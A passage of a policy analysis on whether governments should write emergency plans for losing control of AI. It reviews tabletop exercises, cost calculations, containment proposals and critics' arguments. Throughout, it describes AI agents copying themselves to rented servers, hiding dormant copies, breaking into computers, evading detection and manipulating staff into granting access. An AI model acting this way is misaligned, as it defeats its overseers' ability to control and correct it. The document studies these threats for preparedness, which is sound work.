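All four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted to work with China and wished they had a back channel. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that cooperation would depend on. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some participants thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck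 equipment needed for the recovery.

Shutting systems down selectively was just as difficult. Participants did not know which systems were most at risk, whether the government could coordinate a shutdown, or how much harm the shutdown itself would do. They expected to need cooperation from the companies, some of them foreign, that made and ran the machines. Their three priorities for the future were rapid analysis of AI systems and cyber attacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan. They said the United States had not done the thinking needed to write such a plan or built the capabilities to carry it out.

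In the exercise, groups with quite different experience ran into many of the same obstacles. Jackson describes attribution as a frequent barrier to action across RAND's series, not just in this scenario. The series has grown well beyond these four sessions, and Sytsma and colleagues (2026) drew on 26 games, though theirs were about economic disruption.

The exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is, because the designers wrote it into the scenario and deliberately emphasised loss of control. The participants' wish for a plan is also weaker evidence than it seems. Few people facing a disaster would say they had everything they needed, and RAND designed the sessions to find out which capabilities and playbooks people felt they lacked.

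RAND did not compare groups that had a plan with groups that had none, so the results cannot show how much a plan would have helped. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. If they are right, a plan would have to take effect much earlier, when a model had reached only its first few rented computers.

### When a plan would pay for itself

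Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophic loss of control, but a government can calculate how high the chance must be to justify the cost of a plan. Suppose the event has a yearly probability *p* and would cause a loss of *L* dollars. A plan costs *C* dollars a year and would reduce that loss by a fraction *r*. The plan then saves an average of *p* × *r* × *L* dollars a year, so it pays for itself on average when *p* is greater than *C* / (*r* × *L*).

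As an illustration, take a plan that costs $20 million a year and would cut a $100 billion loss by 5%. It would save $5 billion if the event happened, so it pays for itself if the yearly chance exceeds $20 million divided by $5 billion, which is 0.4%. That is about 2% over five years, or band 3 on the British risk register. These numbers are invented, and the answer changes greatly with them:

| Assumptions | Break-even yearly chance |
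|---|---|
| $20 million a year, $100 billion loss, 5% reduction | 0.4% |
| Plan costs $100 million a year instead | 2% |
| Plan cuts the loss by only 1% | 2% |
| Loss is $10 billion | 4% |
| Loss is $1.4 billion, Stix and colleagues' threshold | about 29% |
| Loss is $1 trillion | 0.04% |
| $100 million a year, $10 billion loss, 1% reduction | 100% |

Under the assumptions in the last row, the plan would break even only if the disaster happened every year. The case for a dedicated plan is therefore strong for very large losses and doubtful for the smallest events that count as loss of control.

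The 10% figure in the survey of officials is not enough to show whether a plan is worth the money, because the annual chance depends on the period the figure covers. A 10% chance spread evenly over 25 years is about 0.42% a year, just above the break-even point in the first row. Over a century, it is about 0.1% a year, well below that point. Humans losing control of AI is also a different event from a $100 billion disaster that people eventually contain.

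False alarms would raise the break-even chance. If the plan created a 1% yearly chance of a needless shutdown costing $1 billion, it would add $10 million to the average annual cost, and the break-even chance would rise from 0.4% to 0.6%. Counting lives saved, or the plan's usefulness in other emergencies, would lower it.

Jackson and his RAND colleague David Frelinger reasoned similarly in their October 2025 report, *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*. According to RAND, they considered what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. The incidents they considered plausible, modelled on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, would cost from millions of dollars to billions or more. Jackson places all of them well below a national or global catastrophe.

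For a $1 billion incident, the illustrative plan would break even if the yearly chance of such an incident were 40%. A chance that high might be realistic if AI accidents become as common as Jackson expects. But a plan for tracking down an escaped model would do little about an agent that deletes a company's code, so frequent small accidents are a better argument for general preparedness than for this kind of plan.

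Insurers could help improve the estimates of loss. The US government has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Estimating the chance of an event and the effect of a plan would still require judgement.

### What AI companies are rehearsing

Curi reported in October 2026 that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had been privately rehearsing for the public and political revolt that might follow an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyber attack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said its exercises covered a range of scenarios and did not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

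Much of this preparation involves educating members of Congress. Executives see no chance of passing regulation now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after the first catastrophe. If governments have no plans of their own, officials will have to improvise while the companies already have proposals, and one of those companies may have built the system responsible. Officials would need the companies' expertise in any case, as participants in RAND's exercise recognised. But they could judge a company's advice more independently if they had already decided when to order a shutdown and who could authorise it.

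### Which premises opponents reject

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West call existential risks from AI speculative. They argue that AI technologists use these risks, and the idea of an arms race, to discard safety thresholds established in the nuclear age. This objection counts against any calculation that relies on extinction to make the loss enormous, but not against emergency plans as such.

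People who want to wait for more evidence doubt the first premise, or at least doubt that it is well enough supported to justify planning. Supporters of general capabilities reject much of the third premise because they think plans for the consequences of many emergencies can also cover AI loss of control. Critics of securitization deny that planning has few drawbacks, and they count secrecy and emergency powers among them.

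In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux warns of a gradual erosion of human agency, a form of passive loss of control that an emergency plan would not address.

The fifth premise matters most because it is the main reason to think that a plan written in advance would reduce the damage. A large enough loss can justify planning for an unlikely event, but only if the plan reduces that loss. There is little direct evidence for this premise. Smith and colleagues have suggested giving future participants draft playbooks to criticise, or the ability to identify the attacker quickly. Comparing groups that face the same crisis with and without a plan would give a first indication of whether a 5% reduction is realistic.

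## What the proposed response plans contain

RAND's *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* offers a standard that could also be applied to plans for AI loss of control. A contingency plan for a major cyber attack should make clear who is responsible for what, which information they must share, how they will coordinate, and how damage might spread from one system to another. Proposals for loss of control are at an earlier stage. They describe what a plan should cover and which powers and tools it would need, but many of those powers and tools do not exist yet.

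Somani and colleagues group their recommendations under detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. Gruetzemacher adds recovery, following the usual cycle for handling cyber incidents. According to Gruetzemacher, the RAND outline by Boudreaux and colleagues focuses on the institutions and governance that a response would need in place.

### Limits set before an incident

Stix and colleagues start with the access that people give an AI system. Researchers do not yet understand well which abilities and tendencies of a model lead to loss of control, but an organisation can always check what it has connected the model to. The authors recommend looking at three things:

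- Deployment context is what the system is for and where it runs. The organisation should decide whether the setting is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure, the military or AI research itself, and test how a failure could spread to connected systems.
- Affordances are the resources and opportunities through which the system can affect the world, such as an internet connection. The organisation should ask whether the task needs each one, and what else it would make possible.
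- Permissions are what the system may do with those resources. It should have only the minimum that the task requires.

In the rented-computer case, the developer could have asked whether a model under test needed internet access or the ability to spend money. Without either, renting a server would have been much harder for the model, whatever its aims.

Stix and colleagues do not expect such limits to hold everywhere. Companies and governments have strong economic and strategic reasons to give AI systems more access, and a future system might manipulate poorly informed staff into granting it. Stix and colleagues therefore expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access to cause loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so the danger would remain even if researchers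 solved alignment. The argument is theoretical, and they attach no probabilities to it. They therefore recommend emergency response plans that are wide-reaching and easy to put into effect, alongside testing and monitoring.

### Detection

Most of the proposals rely on developers to notice a loss of control first. Gruetzemacher argues that, without significant new regulation, only developers are likely to be able to stop a hostile system while the incident is still small, and that each leading developer should therefore write its own incident plan. The plan would include rules for reporting worrying behaviour and automatic cut-offs inside the company.

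Developers would first need to know what to look for, but Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best. Candidates include the seven indicators in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, among them scheming and deception. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on criteria, researchers to develop standard tests, and governments to track computing resources better.

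Better tests would still miss some cases, because a model may behave differently in use than in testing. Models that anyone can download are even harder to monitor, because people can run and modify them on their own machines, where the original developer may never see warning signs.

Some proposals would give people outside the companies a larger role in detection. In a September 2025 report, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience asked the British government to secure access to information about threats from the most advanced AI, according to Nathan Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon. A February 2026 report from the centre, cited by Chin and colleagues, describes a prototype "observatory" for detecting real-world control incidents. Outside audits of the companies are only beginning under the American accord.

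Somebody must then confirm that an alarm is real. Gruetzemacher lists verification as a separate step but leaves it outside the framework, along with detection. The omission is serious because the framework's most drastic measures would require extremely high confidence that the threat was real, which Gruetzemacher accepts may take time to reach.

### Escalation

Somani and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, the point at which a company's problem becomes a government emergency. They recommend that developers write and rehearse escalation procedures. They also recommend that governments consider requiring incident reports, set up channels for developers' employees to raise concerns, and protect those who do.

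RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that, without an agreed threshold, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They made escalation thresholds one of their priorities for preparing for a crisis.

Apollo Research (2025) proposes that developers notify the relevant government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and that the agency coordinate containment across government where necessary. In its example of misuse, somebody uses an AI system to help make a bioweapon, and the agency brings together experts on AI security, bioweapons and pandemics. The same arrangement could work for an escaped model, but the agency would need different people, including some who could deal with cloud companies and foreign governments.

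The agency would also need the power to make companies act. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants a British AI bill to let the government demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models during a crisis. According to Gevao, these powers are part of a framework modelled on Britain's approach to biological security, with four objectives: anticipation, prevention, preparation and response. Preparation would include regular tests of the country's readiness, with leading AI companies taking part.

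Gruetzemacher suggests that authorities escalate to a containment measure when the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage the measure would do. This would prevent officials from shutting down a national network over a minor escape, but it works badly if they count only the damage so far, which is close to zero during the first weekend in the rented-computer case.

A rule based on expected damage would allow earlier action. Suppose, hypothetically, that closing part of a cloud company's service would cost $1 billion, and that the copies have a 2% chance of eventually causing $100 billion of damage. If the closure were certain to stop them, it would prevent an average of $2 billion in damage and would be worth ordering. If it had only a 50% chance of working, it would prevent an average of $1 billion and break even. In a real emergency, officials would have to estimate the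 probability of damage within hours, and a small change in their estimate could reverse the decision.

### Containment

Gruetzemacher has written the most detailed account of how to match containment to the type of incident. The taxonomy first divides incidents by whether people can regain control. Governments need a response plan for incidents in which people can regain control at extreme sacrifice, but they can only try to prevent the others.

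Recoverable incidents are either adversarial or accidental. In an adversarial incident, an AI system intentionally undermines human control and may adapt to whatever responders do. In an accidental one, control fails because of how systems interact.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which automatically disconnect systems quickly and let people restore them soon afterwards. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when they exceed safety limits. An AI circuit-breaker should leave systems disconnected if it fails. Governments could install them now with fairly little political difficulty.

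An adversarial system could simply resume its activities once a circuit-breaker reset. Responders would instead take increasingly severe measures, with more senior officials authorising each step, and keep each measure in force until they had verified that the threat was gone. The measures fall into three classes:

- Class 0 is local and disrupts no more than a single data centre. Responders might increase monitoring or isolate particular machines.
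- Class 1 restricts important infrastructure. Authorities might close a cloud company's operations in a region, divide up networks or disable robots.
- Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as electricity. It would probably harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care, so Gruetzemacher reserves it for when humanity is about to lose power over its future.

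A system's class depends on how capable it is and how deeply it has established itself. A capable system that has just escaped and has no backup copies yet is in what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window". It is dangerous but still depends on computers that responders can identify. The copied model may be in this position during its first weekend. A less capable system that spreads widely becomes a swarm, which is hard to eradicate. The worst case is a system that is both capable and well established.

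The framework does not explain how responders would tell an adversarial incident from an accidental one. They could easily get it wrong, since participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise could not tell at first whether an AI system, terrorists or China had attacked them. Mistaking an adversarial incident for an accident could let a hostile system back onto the network, and the opposite mistake could keep hospitals and banks offline longer than necessary.

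Ordinary security tools such as firewalls and malware detection would help in the early stages. Somani and colleagues call them essential but possibly insufficient, and warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They want developers to prepare quick, flexible measures, and they call for more research on containment methods.

Responders must stop the system from acting and then remove it, a step Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralisation, because any surviving copies could start running again when the networks return. A hostile system might hide dormant copies for this purpose. The only certain remedy Gruetzemacher offers is to leave some or all of the restrictions in place indefinitely, which few governments would choose.

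### Last-resort options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that might work against a catastrophically dangerous AI system that had spread around the world. In theory, the United States could take these measures alone, at short notice and with global effect.

The most targeted proposal is to send specialised AI tools against the out-of-control system. One type would compete with it for computing power, and another would find and delete it. Both are speculative, and people might lose control of the tools as well. Gruetzemacher adds that the second type would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. Vermeer proposes using the tools for containment, while Gruetzemacher thinks they would be more useful for removing a system that responders had already contained, because the tools would not immediately cut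 off the computers and power the system depends on.

Shutting down the internet could slow the system's spread and make it harder for copies to work together. But the internet has many alternative routes and few central points of failure, so even a coordinated attempt would probably leave parts of it running. A shutdown would also badly disrupt finance, public safety and other services. The copies would still exist, and people would have to organise their removal without the internet.

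An electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons detonated at high altitude could disable electronics over a wide area. Nobody can reliably predict how much equipment the pulse would destroy, since buildings provide shielding and many modern devices have some protection. The pulse could cripple power grids, and other nuclear states might mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer points out that it would also have to harm the AI system more than it harmed people's ability to keep fighting that system.

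Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI system that has spread globally. The study calls for coordination and planning before a crisis, but puts the most emphasis on preventing such a spread. It is preliminary and examines three extreme measures, leaving out local ones such as cutting power to a group of data centres. Vermeer thinks local measures would probably be better when responders know where to aim them. The findings therefore support planning for the first hours of an escape more than planning to fight a system that has already spread worldwide.

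### Recovery and resilience

After a serious incident, people would have to repair the damage from both the AI system and the response. Gruetzemacher expects shutdowns lasting days to cause severe shortages, because supply chains depend on digital systems. Recovery should be quick, but it should also preserve continuity of government and leave people free to change course later. Restoring electricity would not be enough if the recovery left a few people in charge indefinitely.

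Emergency agencies know how to restore electricity and distribute food, but they have less experience reconnecting computers that may contain a hostile AI system. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" and keeping them there until responders have verified that the threat is gone, and says data centres may need a version of safe mode designed for this purpose.

Gruetzemacher proposes building resilience to scenarios in which people could never regain control. Experts would try to list every such scenario and find a way to make each one recoverable. Suppose an AI system controlled the power grid and nobody could switch it off. If every large power station had a physical shut-off that people controlled and software could not override, people could still cut the system's electricity. This would cause a terrible blackout, but the loss of control would not be permanent.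 Robot hardware could similarly be designed to stop working unless people regularly renewed its authorisation.

The idea is to rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a far more intelligent system could not get around. Gruetzemacher calls this politically easier than slowing AI development, and it may be, but it would be a very large project. Nobody can be sure of having listed every scenario, and it is unclear which organisation could manage the work. The examples also depend on today's secure systems withstanding a superintelligent attacker. A physical switch would not help if the AI had persuaded its operators not to use it.

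A second kind of resilience would reduce the harm caused by the response itself. If a country had reserves of food and medicine and some backup power, its leaders might be more willing to order a shutdown when they needed one. Gruetzemacher also thinks credible containment measures could deter an AI system from trying to take control. This is more speculative, since it depends on the system weighing its chances as planners expect.

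### How the proposals compare

The proposals mostly complement one another because they deal with different stages and kinds of incident. Each depends on something governments or companies would have to provide first.

| Proposal | Main stage | Main contents | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Before an incident | Limit each system's setting, resources and permissions; write emergency plans | Organisations willing to give up some useful access |
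| Boudreaux and colleagues | Before an incident | Outline of the institutions and governance a response needs | Governments willing to create them |
| Somani and colleagues | Detection to containment | Shared criteria, escalation procedures, rapid containment | Agreement on definitions and thresholds |
| Apollo Research | Escalation | Developers report within 24 hours; one agency coordinates | An agency with that job |
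| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | All, with emphasis on government powers | Information, readiness tests and emergency powers over AI companies | New British legislation |
| Gruetzemacher | Containment and recovery | Measures matched to the type and severity of incident; resilience | Reliable verification and foreign cooperation |
| Vermeer | Last resort | Assessment of three global technical measures | Conditions that are unlikely to hold |

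### The copied model under a composite plan

Together, the proposals make a rough plan. The table applies it to the model that copied itself to rented computers abroad, assuming that the developer is British and the escape happens in early December 2026. It shows who would most plausibly act at each step and whether the necessary authority and tools exist. "Missing" means that no published British document provides them specifically for this kind of incident.

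| Step | Who would act | Authority | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restrict the model's access during testing | Developer | Exists | Exists |
| 2. Notice that the weights have left | Developer | Exists | Exists, with little outside checking |
| 3. Notify the government within 24 hours | Developer | **Missing:** no AI-specific duty to report | Exists, but no agency is publicly assigned to receive the report |
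| 4. Confirm that the escape is real | AI Security Institute | **Missing:** no specific power to demand the company's records | Partly exists: the institute has the expertise |
| 5. Declare an emergency and appoint a lead | Cabinet Office | **Missing:** no published trigger or lead department | Exists: general crisis arrangements |
| 6. Direct the developer to stop the original and help identify copies | Lead department | **Missing:** no AI-specific emergency power | Exists for the original |
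| 7. Have the hosting company shut down the known copies | Authorities in the host country | **Missing:** Britain cannot give the order | Exists once someone has identified the machines |
| 8. Search for further copies | Cloud companies in several countries | **Missing:** no agreed international procedure | **Missing:** no reliable way to search everywhere |
| 9. Establish that no copies remain | Lead department and AI Security Institute | **Missing:** nobody assigned to decide | **Missing:** no reliable test |
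| 10. Restore services and share the lessons | Government and companies | Exists for ordinary recovery | Partly exists: near-miss reporting is still under consideration |

In this example the first step has failed, perhaps because a researcher gave the model internet access for one test and forgot to remove it. The second step works, and the company calls the government on Saturday evening. After that, the response depends on goodwill. A cooperative company could report the escape, share its records and stop the original model without a legal order, and the hosting company could close the account for breaking its rules. If the model had made only one copy, the incident might end by Sunday.

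The missing powers matter more if a company refuses to cooperate. The developer might dispute that the copies are dangerous, or the hosting company might not want to cut off a paying customer at a foreign government's request. Ministers could deal with some of this in advance by choosing a lead department and publishing a contact number, neither of which needs new technology. Parliament could grant the powers that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed, and diplomats could agree on a procedure for urgent requests with the countries that host many data centres.

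British officials are already considering several of these steps. The Cabinet Office said in October that the details of any reporting measures would be worked out with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would carry them out. It also acknowledged that responding to a major incident involving AI agents would require new expertise and capabilities.

Better laws would help less with the search and the final check. A government could order every cloud company on its territory to look for the model, but the companies would need a reliable way to recognise it, and a copy might be on a private computer or in a country that refused to help. If responders could not find the remaining copies, they would have to choose between leaving them in place and moving from Class 0 to Class 1. Gruetzemacher warns that moving to Class 1 could mean disrupting infrastructure indiscriminately,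 because nobody would know which parts the system was using.

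## The case for waiting until there is more evidence

People who would hold off on a dedicated plan make four main arguments. The first is that the scenario is too uncertain to plan against. This argument comes mostly from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and it resembles the British government's position in March 2026, when a minister said the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps. The second is that a plan for the wrong scenario would mislead the people relying on it. The sociologist Lee Clarke's research on failed disaster plans supports this, though it is not about AI. The third and fourth are that planners have more pressing work and that an official plan would make a speculative threat seem more credible. Both come largely from critics of the AI safety movement.

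### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly and are most careful where mistakes are dangerous. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to find out whether it is. When astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, for example, further measurements resolved the question.

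"AI as Normal Technology" doubts that AI will escape human control, mainly because a system has to behave well in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The paper treats deception by models as an engineering problem and argues that advances in AI would also make deception easier to detect.

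The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a weakness in this reasoning, because tests are supposed to catch unsafe systems before anyone relies on them, and the damage happened during a test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was for internal research only, and the company was testing it with reduced safeguards.

Kapoor and Narayanan changed their position in September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They wrote that they had paid too little attention to the risks of developing and evaluating models, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They now see an urgent need for technical and policy measures to prevent loss-of-control incidents, and want the law to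 make clear that companies are liable for what their AI agents do.

They still reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and would rather build defences against specific dangers, starting with cyber attacks. They also think the summer's incidents supported their "continuity hypothesis", because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm. This is probably the best remaining reason to wait, since officials will have warning and can plan then if small failures reliably come before large ones. But the public record contains only the incidents that somebody noticed, so it cannot show how often agents hide their tracks successfully.

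The two have indicated what would change their minds, while British ministers have set no condition for changing theirs. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote talk published on 13 July 2026, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

### Planning under uncertainty

The House of Lords Library told peers in January 2026 that uncertainty about the likelihood, nature and timing of loss-of-control incidents made policy difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that estimates of AI risk have no meaningful foundation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Neither method works for an AI catastrophe, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their figures can differ by orders of magnitude. This is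 a serious objection to justifying an expensive plan by calculating its break-even probability.

Someone who accepts such calculations could still prefer to wait, because research might show that the danger isn't real. Suppose a year of research would settle the question. Let *q* be the chance that the danger is real, *p* the chance of a disaster that year if it is, *K* the one-off cost of a plan and *S* the loss the plan would prevent. Waiting saves (1 − *q*) × *K* on average, because the government never pays for a plan it doesn't need. The average loss from waiting is *q* × *p* × *S*, because a disaster might happen before the plan exists.

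Suppose a hypothetical plan costs $20 million and would prevent $5 billion of damage. If the danger has a 50% chance of being real, waiting is better when *p* is below 0.4%. If that chance is only 10%, waiting is better when *p* is below 3.6%.

The case for waiting assumes that a year of research would settle the question, which is doubtful. The Bletchley declaration called a better understanding of AI risks "especially urgent" in November 2023, and three years later experts still disagree about loss of control. If the research remains inconclusive, the government will keep running the risk without learning whether a contingency plan would have been a waste of money.

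Planners also reply that they don't need to know how likely the worst outcome is. The Institute for Security and Technology, for example, wants technical staff and executives to agree on a response before a system crosses a critical threshold.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own test for good policy supports some planning. They recommend "no regret" policies, which would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong. Their examples include early warning systems, reporting of adverse events and more technical expertise in government. A short document naming a lead department and a phone number would easily pass this test. A law that let ministers close a cloud company's data centres might not, because Narayanan and Kapoor also think the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. Uncertainty is therefore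 a much weaker argument against cheap preparations than against expensive or coercive ones.

### Fantasy documents

A plan that cannot work can be worse than useless if people believe in it. In *Mission Improbable*, Clarke (1999) studied plans for rebuilding society after a nuclear war, evacuating people after a nuclear meltdown and cleaning up huge oil spills. Organisations had little or no experience of such disasters. Clarke calls their plans "fantasy documents", which have no chance of succeeding but serve as symbols of control for the organisation and the public. In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) says such planning is meant to reassure various constituencies.

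Clarke had examined the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in more detail than any other. Shortly after midnight on 24 March 1989, the tanker ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and lost nearly 11 million gallons of oil. At least five contingency plans covered such an accident. The most relevant was that of Alyeska, the oil companies' pipeline consortium, which was responsible for the immediate response. Alyeska's plan was 248 pages long, and perhaps two-thirds of those pages were maps and equipment lists.

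State regulators had insisted that Alyeska plan for a spill of 200,000 barrels, about three-quarters of what the *Exxon Valdez* lost. The company called such a spill "highly unlikely" and gave it two pages of detail. Clarke found in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* that the planners had assumed nearly ideal conditions, including lighter winds than in their scenario for a much smaller spill. They expected crews to recover half the oil at sea and only about 5% of it to remain in the environment.

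On the night of the accident, the barge that carried floating barriers, or booms, had been unloaded, and reloading it took 10 hours. Crews did not surround the ship with booms until at least 35 hours after the accident. There were 4,000 gallons of chemical dispersant on hand, but an effective response would have needed nearly 500,000. Clarke doubts that more determination would have helped much, because the slick was too large for even the best equipment of the time.

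The state's environmental regulator had approved the plan, and Alyeska had disbanded its dedicated spill team in the early 1980s. If the plan had made clear that nobody could clean up a spill of this size, regulators might have demanded safer shipping. A fantasy document therefore starts doing harm before the disaster, because it makes a dangerous activity look manageable.

A plan for AI loss of control could easily fail in the same way. The table compares Alyeska's assumptions with those planners might make about a model that has copied itself to rented computers.

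| Alyeska's assumption | What happened | Comparable assumption about an escaped model |
|---|---|---|
| Light winds and calm seas | Winds reached 70 miles an hour by the third day | The hosting company answers at the weekend and cooperates |
| Dispersant would arrive within hours | Less than 1% of the amount needed was on hand | Responders have a reliable way to search for copies |
| Organisations would coordinate without difficulty | Officials were unwilling to make important decisions on their own | Every agency knows who is in charge |
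| About 5% of the oil would remain | Oil reached almost 1,100 miles of shoreline within two weeks | Responders find and delete every copy |

A plan that promised to find every copy of an escaped AI, or to defeat one that had already spread around the world, would be a fantasy document today. Vermeer's study of last-resort measures found that existing tools were unlikely to defeat such a system. A plan for the first two days could be realistic if the developer and the hosting company cooperated. Planners could keep it realistic by running the exercise with a hosting company that refuses to help, and by listing the steps that nobody yet knows how to carry out. Ministers who read that list would have less reason to believe they could reverse an escape, and so more reason to prevent one.

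### Whether the right scenario is enough

Pandemic planning gives some support to the argument that a plan for the wrong scenario misleads, since British officials prepared for influenza and then faced a coronavirus. Advocates of planning respond by preparing for several kinds of incident, as Gruetzemacher does. Officials would then not be relying on one scenario, though they could still miss a kind of incident that nobody had thought of.

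Getting the scenario right is not enough either. In 1998 Hurricane Georges narrowly missed New Orleans. Emergency planners realised how badly prepared the region was and sought federal money for a plan from 1999, but they did not hold an exercise until July 2004. More than 300 participants worked through an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam, which flooded the city, stranded hundreds of thousands of people and left hospitals with failing generators. Hurricane Katrina struck 13 months later, and many of the same things happened.

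Most of the delays described in *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's inquiry, were mundane. The federal emergency agency, FEMA, did not answer the first request for funding. When money arrived in 2004, the planners had six weeks to prepare, so they held the exercise first and intended to write the plan from its results. They dropped evacuation before the storm to cut costs, and FEMA witnesses said other studies had covered it. FEMA then postponed a follow-up session because it could not find $15,000 for travel. In late July 2005 participants reported that transport planning was "less than 10% done". New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers.

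The participants wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a hurricane arrived. FEMA received the draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina's landfall. The buses should already have been waiting by then, but no level of government had arranged them.

The unfinished work still helped. Rescue crews used a method from the exercise, taking people to the nearest high ground so that others could move them to medical centres, although the second step often failed. On the night before landfall, FEMA staff searched the draft for federal tasks that nobody had started. The inquiry concluded that the exercise had improved the response, which could have been far better if planners had finished earlier. State and local officials also said that ideas from Pam had reduced deaths and damage, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm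 response drill* (2006). Neither the inquiry's conclusion nor the officials' claim is based on a controlled comparison, and the officials were defending their own record.

The Hurricane Pam exercise suggests that even a rough plan for loss of control is worth writing, but that a plan without money or senior attention is unlikely to achieve much. The FEMA director, the governor of Louisiana and the mayor of New Orleans all missed the exercise. Its designers could also base their storm on decades of research into hurricanes and floods, an advantage that AI planners lack.

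### Competition for attention

Pam also supports the argument that planners' time is scarce. The project stalled in 2002 partly because FEMA had moved staff to homeland security. People were moved from a familiar threat to a newer and more dramatic one, and critics fear that attention to loss of control will draw people away from other work on AI in the same way.

Some sceptics did not change their minds after the summer. In late September, Sinha (2026) wrote in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" popular debate and policy conversations, and that this seemed to happen at least once a year. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in 2025 that, if AI is a normal technology, harms such as job losses, discrimination and mass surveillance are far more important than the catastrophic risks. A government that agrees with them might reasonably focus its limited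 expertise on those harms first.

It is hard to tell whether concern about rogue AI crowds out other work, because public debate about it doesn't show that officials have dropped anything else. Much depends on who would write the plan. An emergency planner working on an escaped model would otherwise be preparing for floods or power failures, not investigating biased hiring software. Conflict is more likely over cyber security specialists, whom governments already need for attacks by people using AI agents. Planners can reduce this conflict by giving lawyers and diplomats the first tasks, such as finding out which laws apply and whom to contact abroad. Scarcity is still a strong argument against a large programme of equipment and specialist teams, but a much weaker one against spending a few weeks working out who is responsible for what.

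### Lending credit to a speculative threat

Officials' choices affect what the public takes seriously. *AI as Social Technology*, by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, traces current debates about AI to science fiction of the 1990s and calls it a scandal that this fiction's vision of superintelligence still shapes them. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the paper in May 2026, before the summer's escapes. In their view, a government plan for losing control of AI could make fiction look like an official forecast. Such a plan might also benefit AI companies by making their products seem very powerful.

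This argument has lost much of its force since governments began discussing the threat openly. In 2025 the head of MI5, without predicting disaster, said it would be "reckless to ignore" AI's potential to cause harm. A plan could also leave out superintelligence and rest only on the possibility that an AI agent might break into other computers or copy itself. Agents had already broken into other computers by the summer of 2026. Even *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) accepts that AI systems still pose risks.

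Sinha argues that the terms people use for AI distort their understanding of it and misdirect public concern, and criticises President Trump's adoption of "super intelligence" for this reason. The term appears throughout the federal practices of October 2026, though a sceptic could accept the practices' definition of a control incident.

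## The case for general capabilities instead of a dedicated plan

A government could accept that AI systems might escape human control and still decide not to write a plan for it. It could instead work on things that help in many emergencies, such as a crisis centre that runs well at weekends or hospitals with their own generators. Mengesha and colleagues call investments that suit only one scenario "a poor bet" because any single scenario, even the most likely, may never happen as predicted.

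### Common consequences or a range of scenarios

All-hazards planning, the approach behind the US National Response Framework, focuses on the consequences that emergencies share. It took hold in the United States after 1979, when the new federal agency FEMA combined civil defence against nuclear attack with relief for natural disasters. The UK government says it cannot perfectly predict how risks will unfold, so it prepares for effects such as disrupted services "regardless of their cause".

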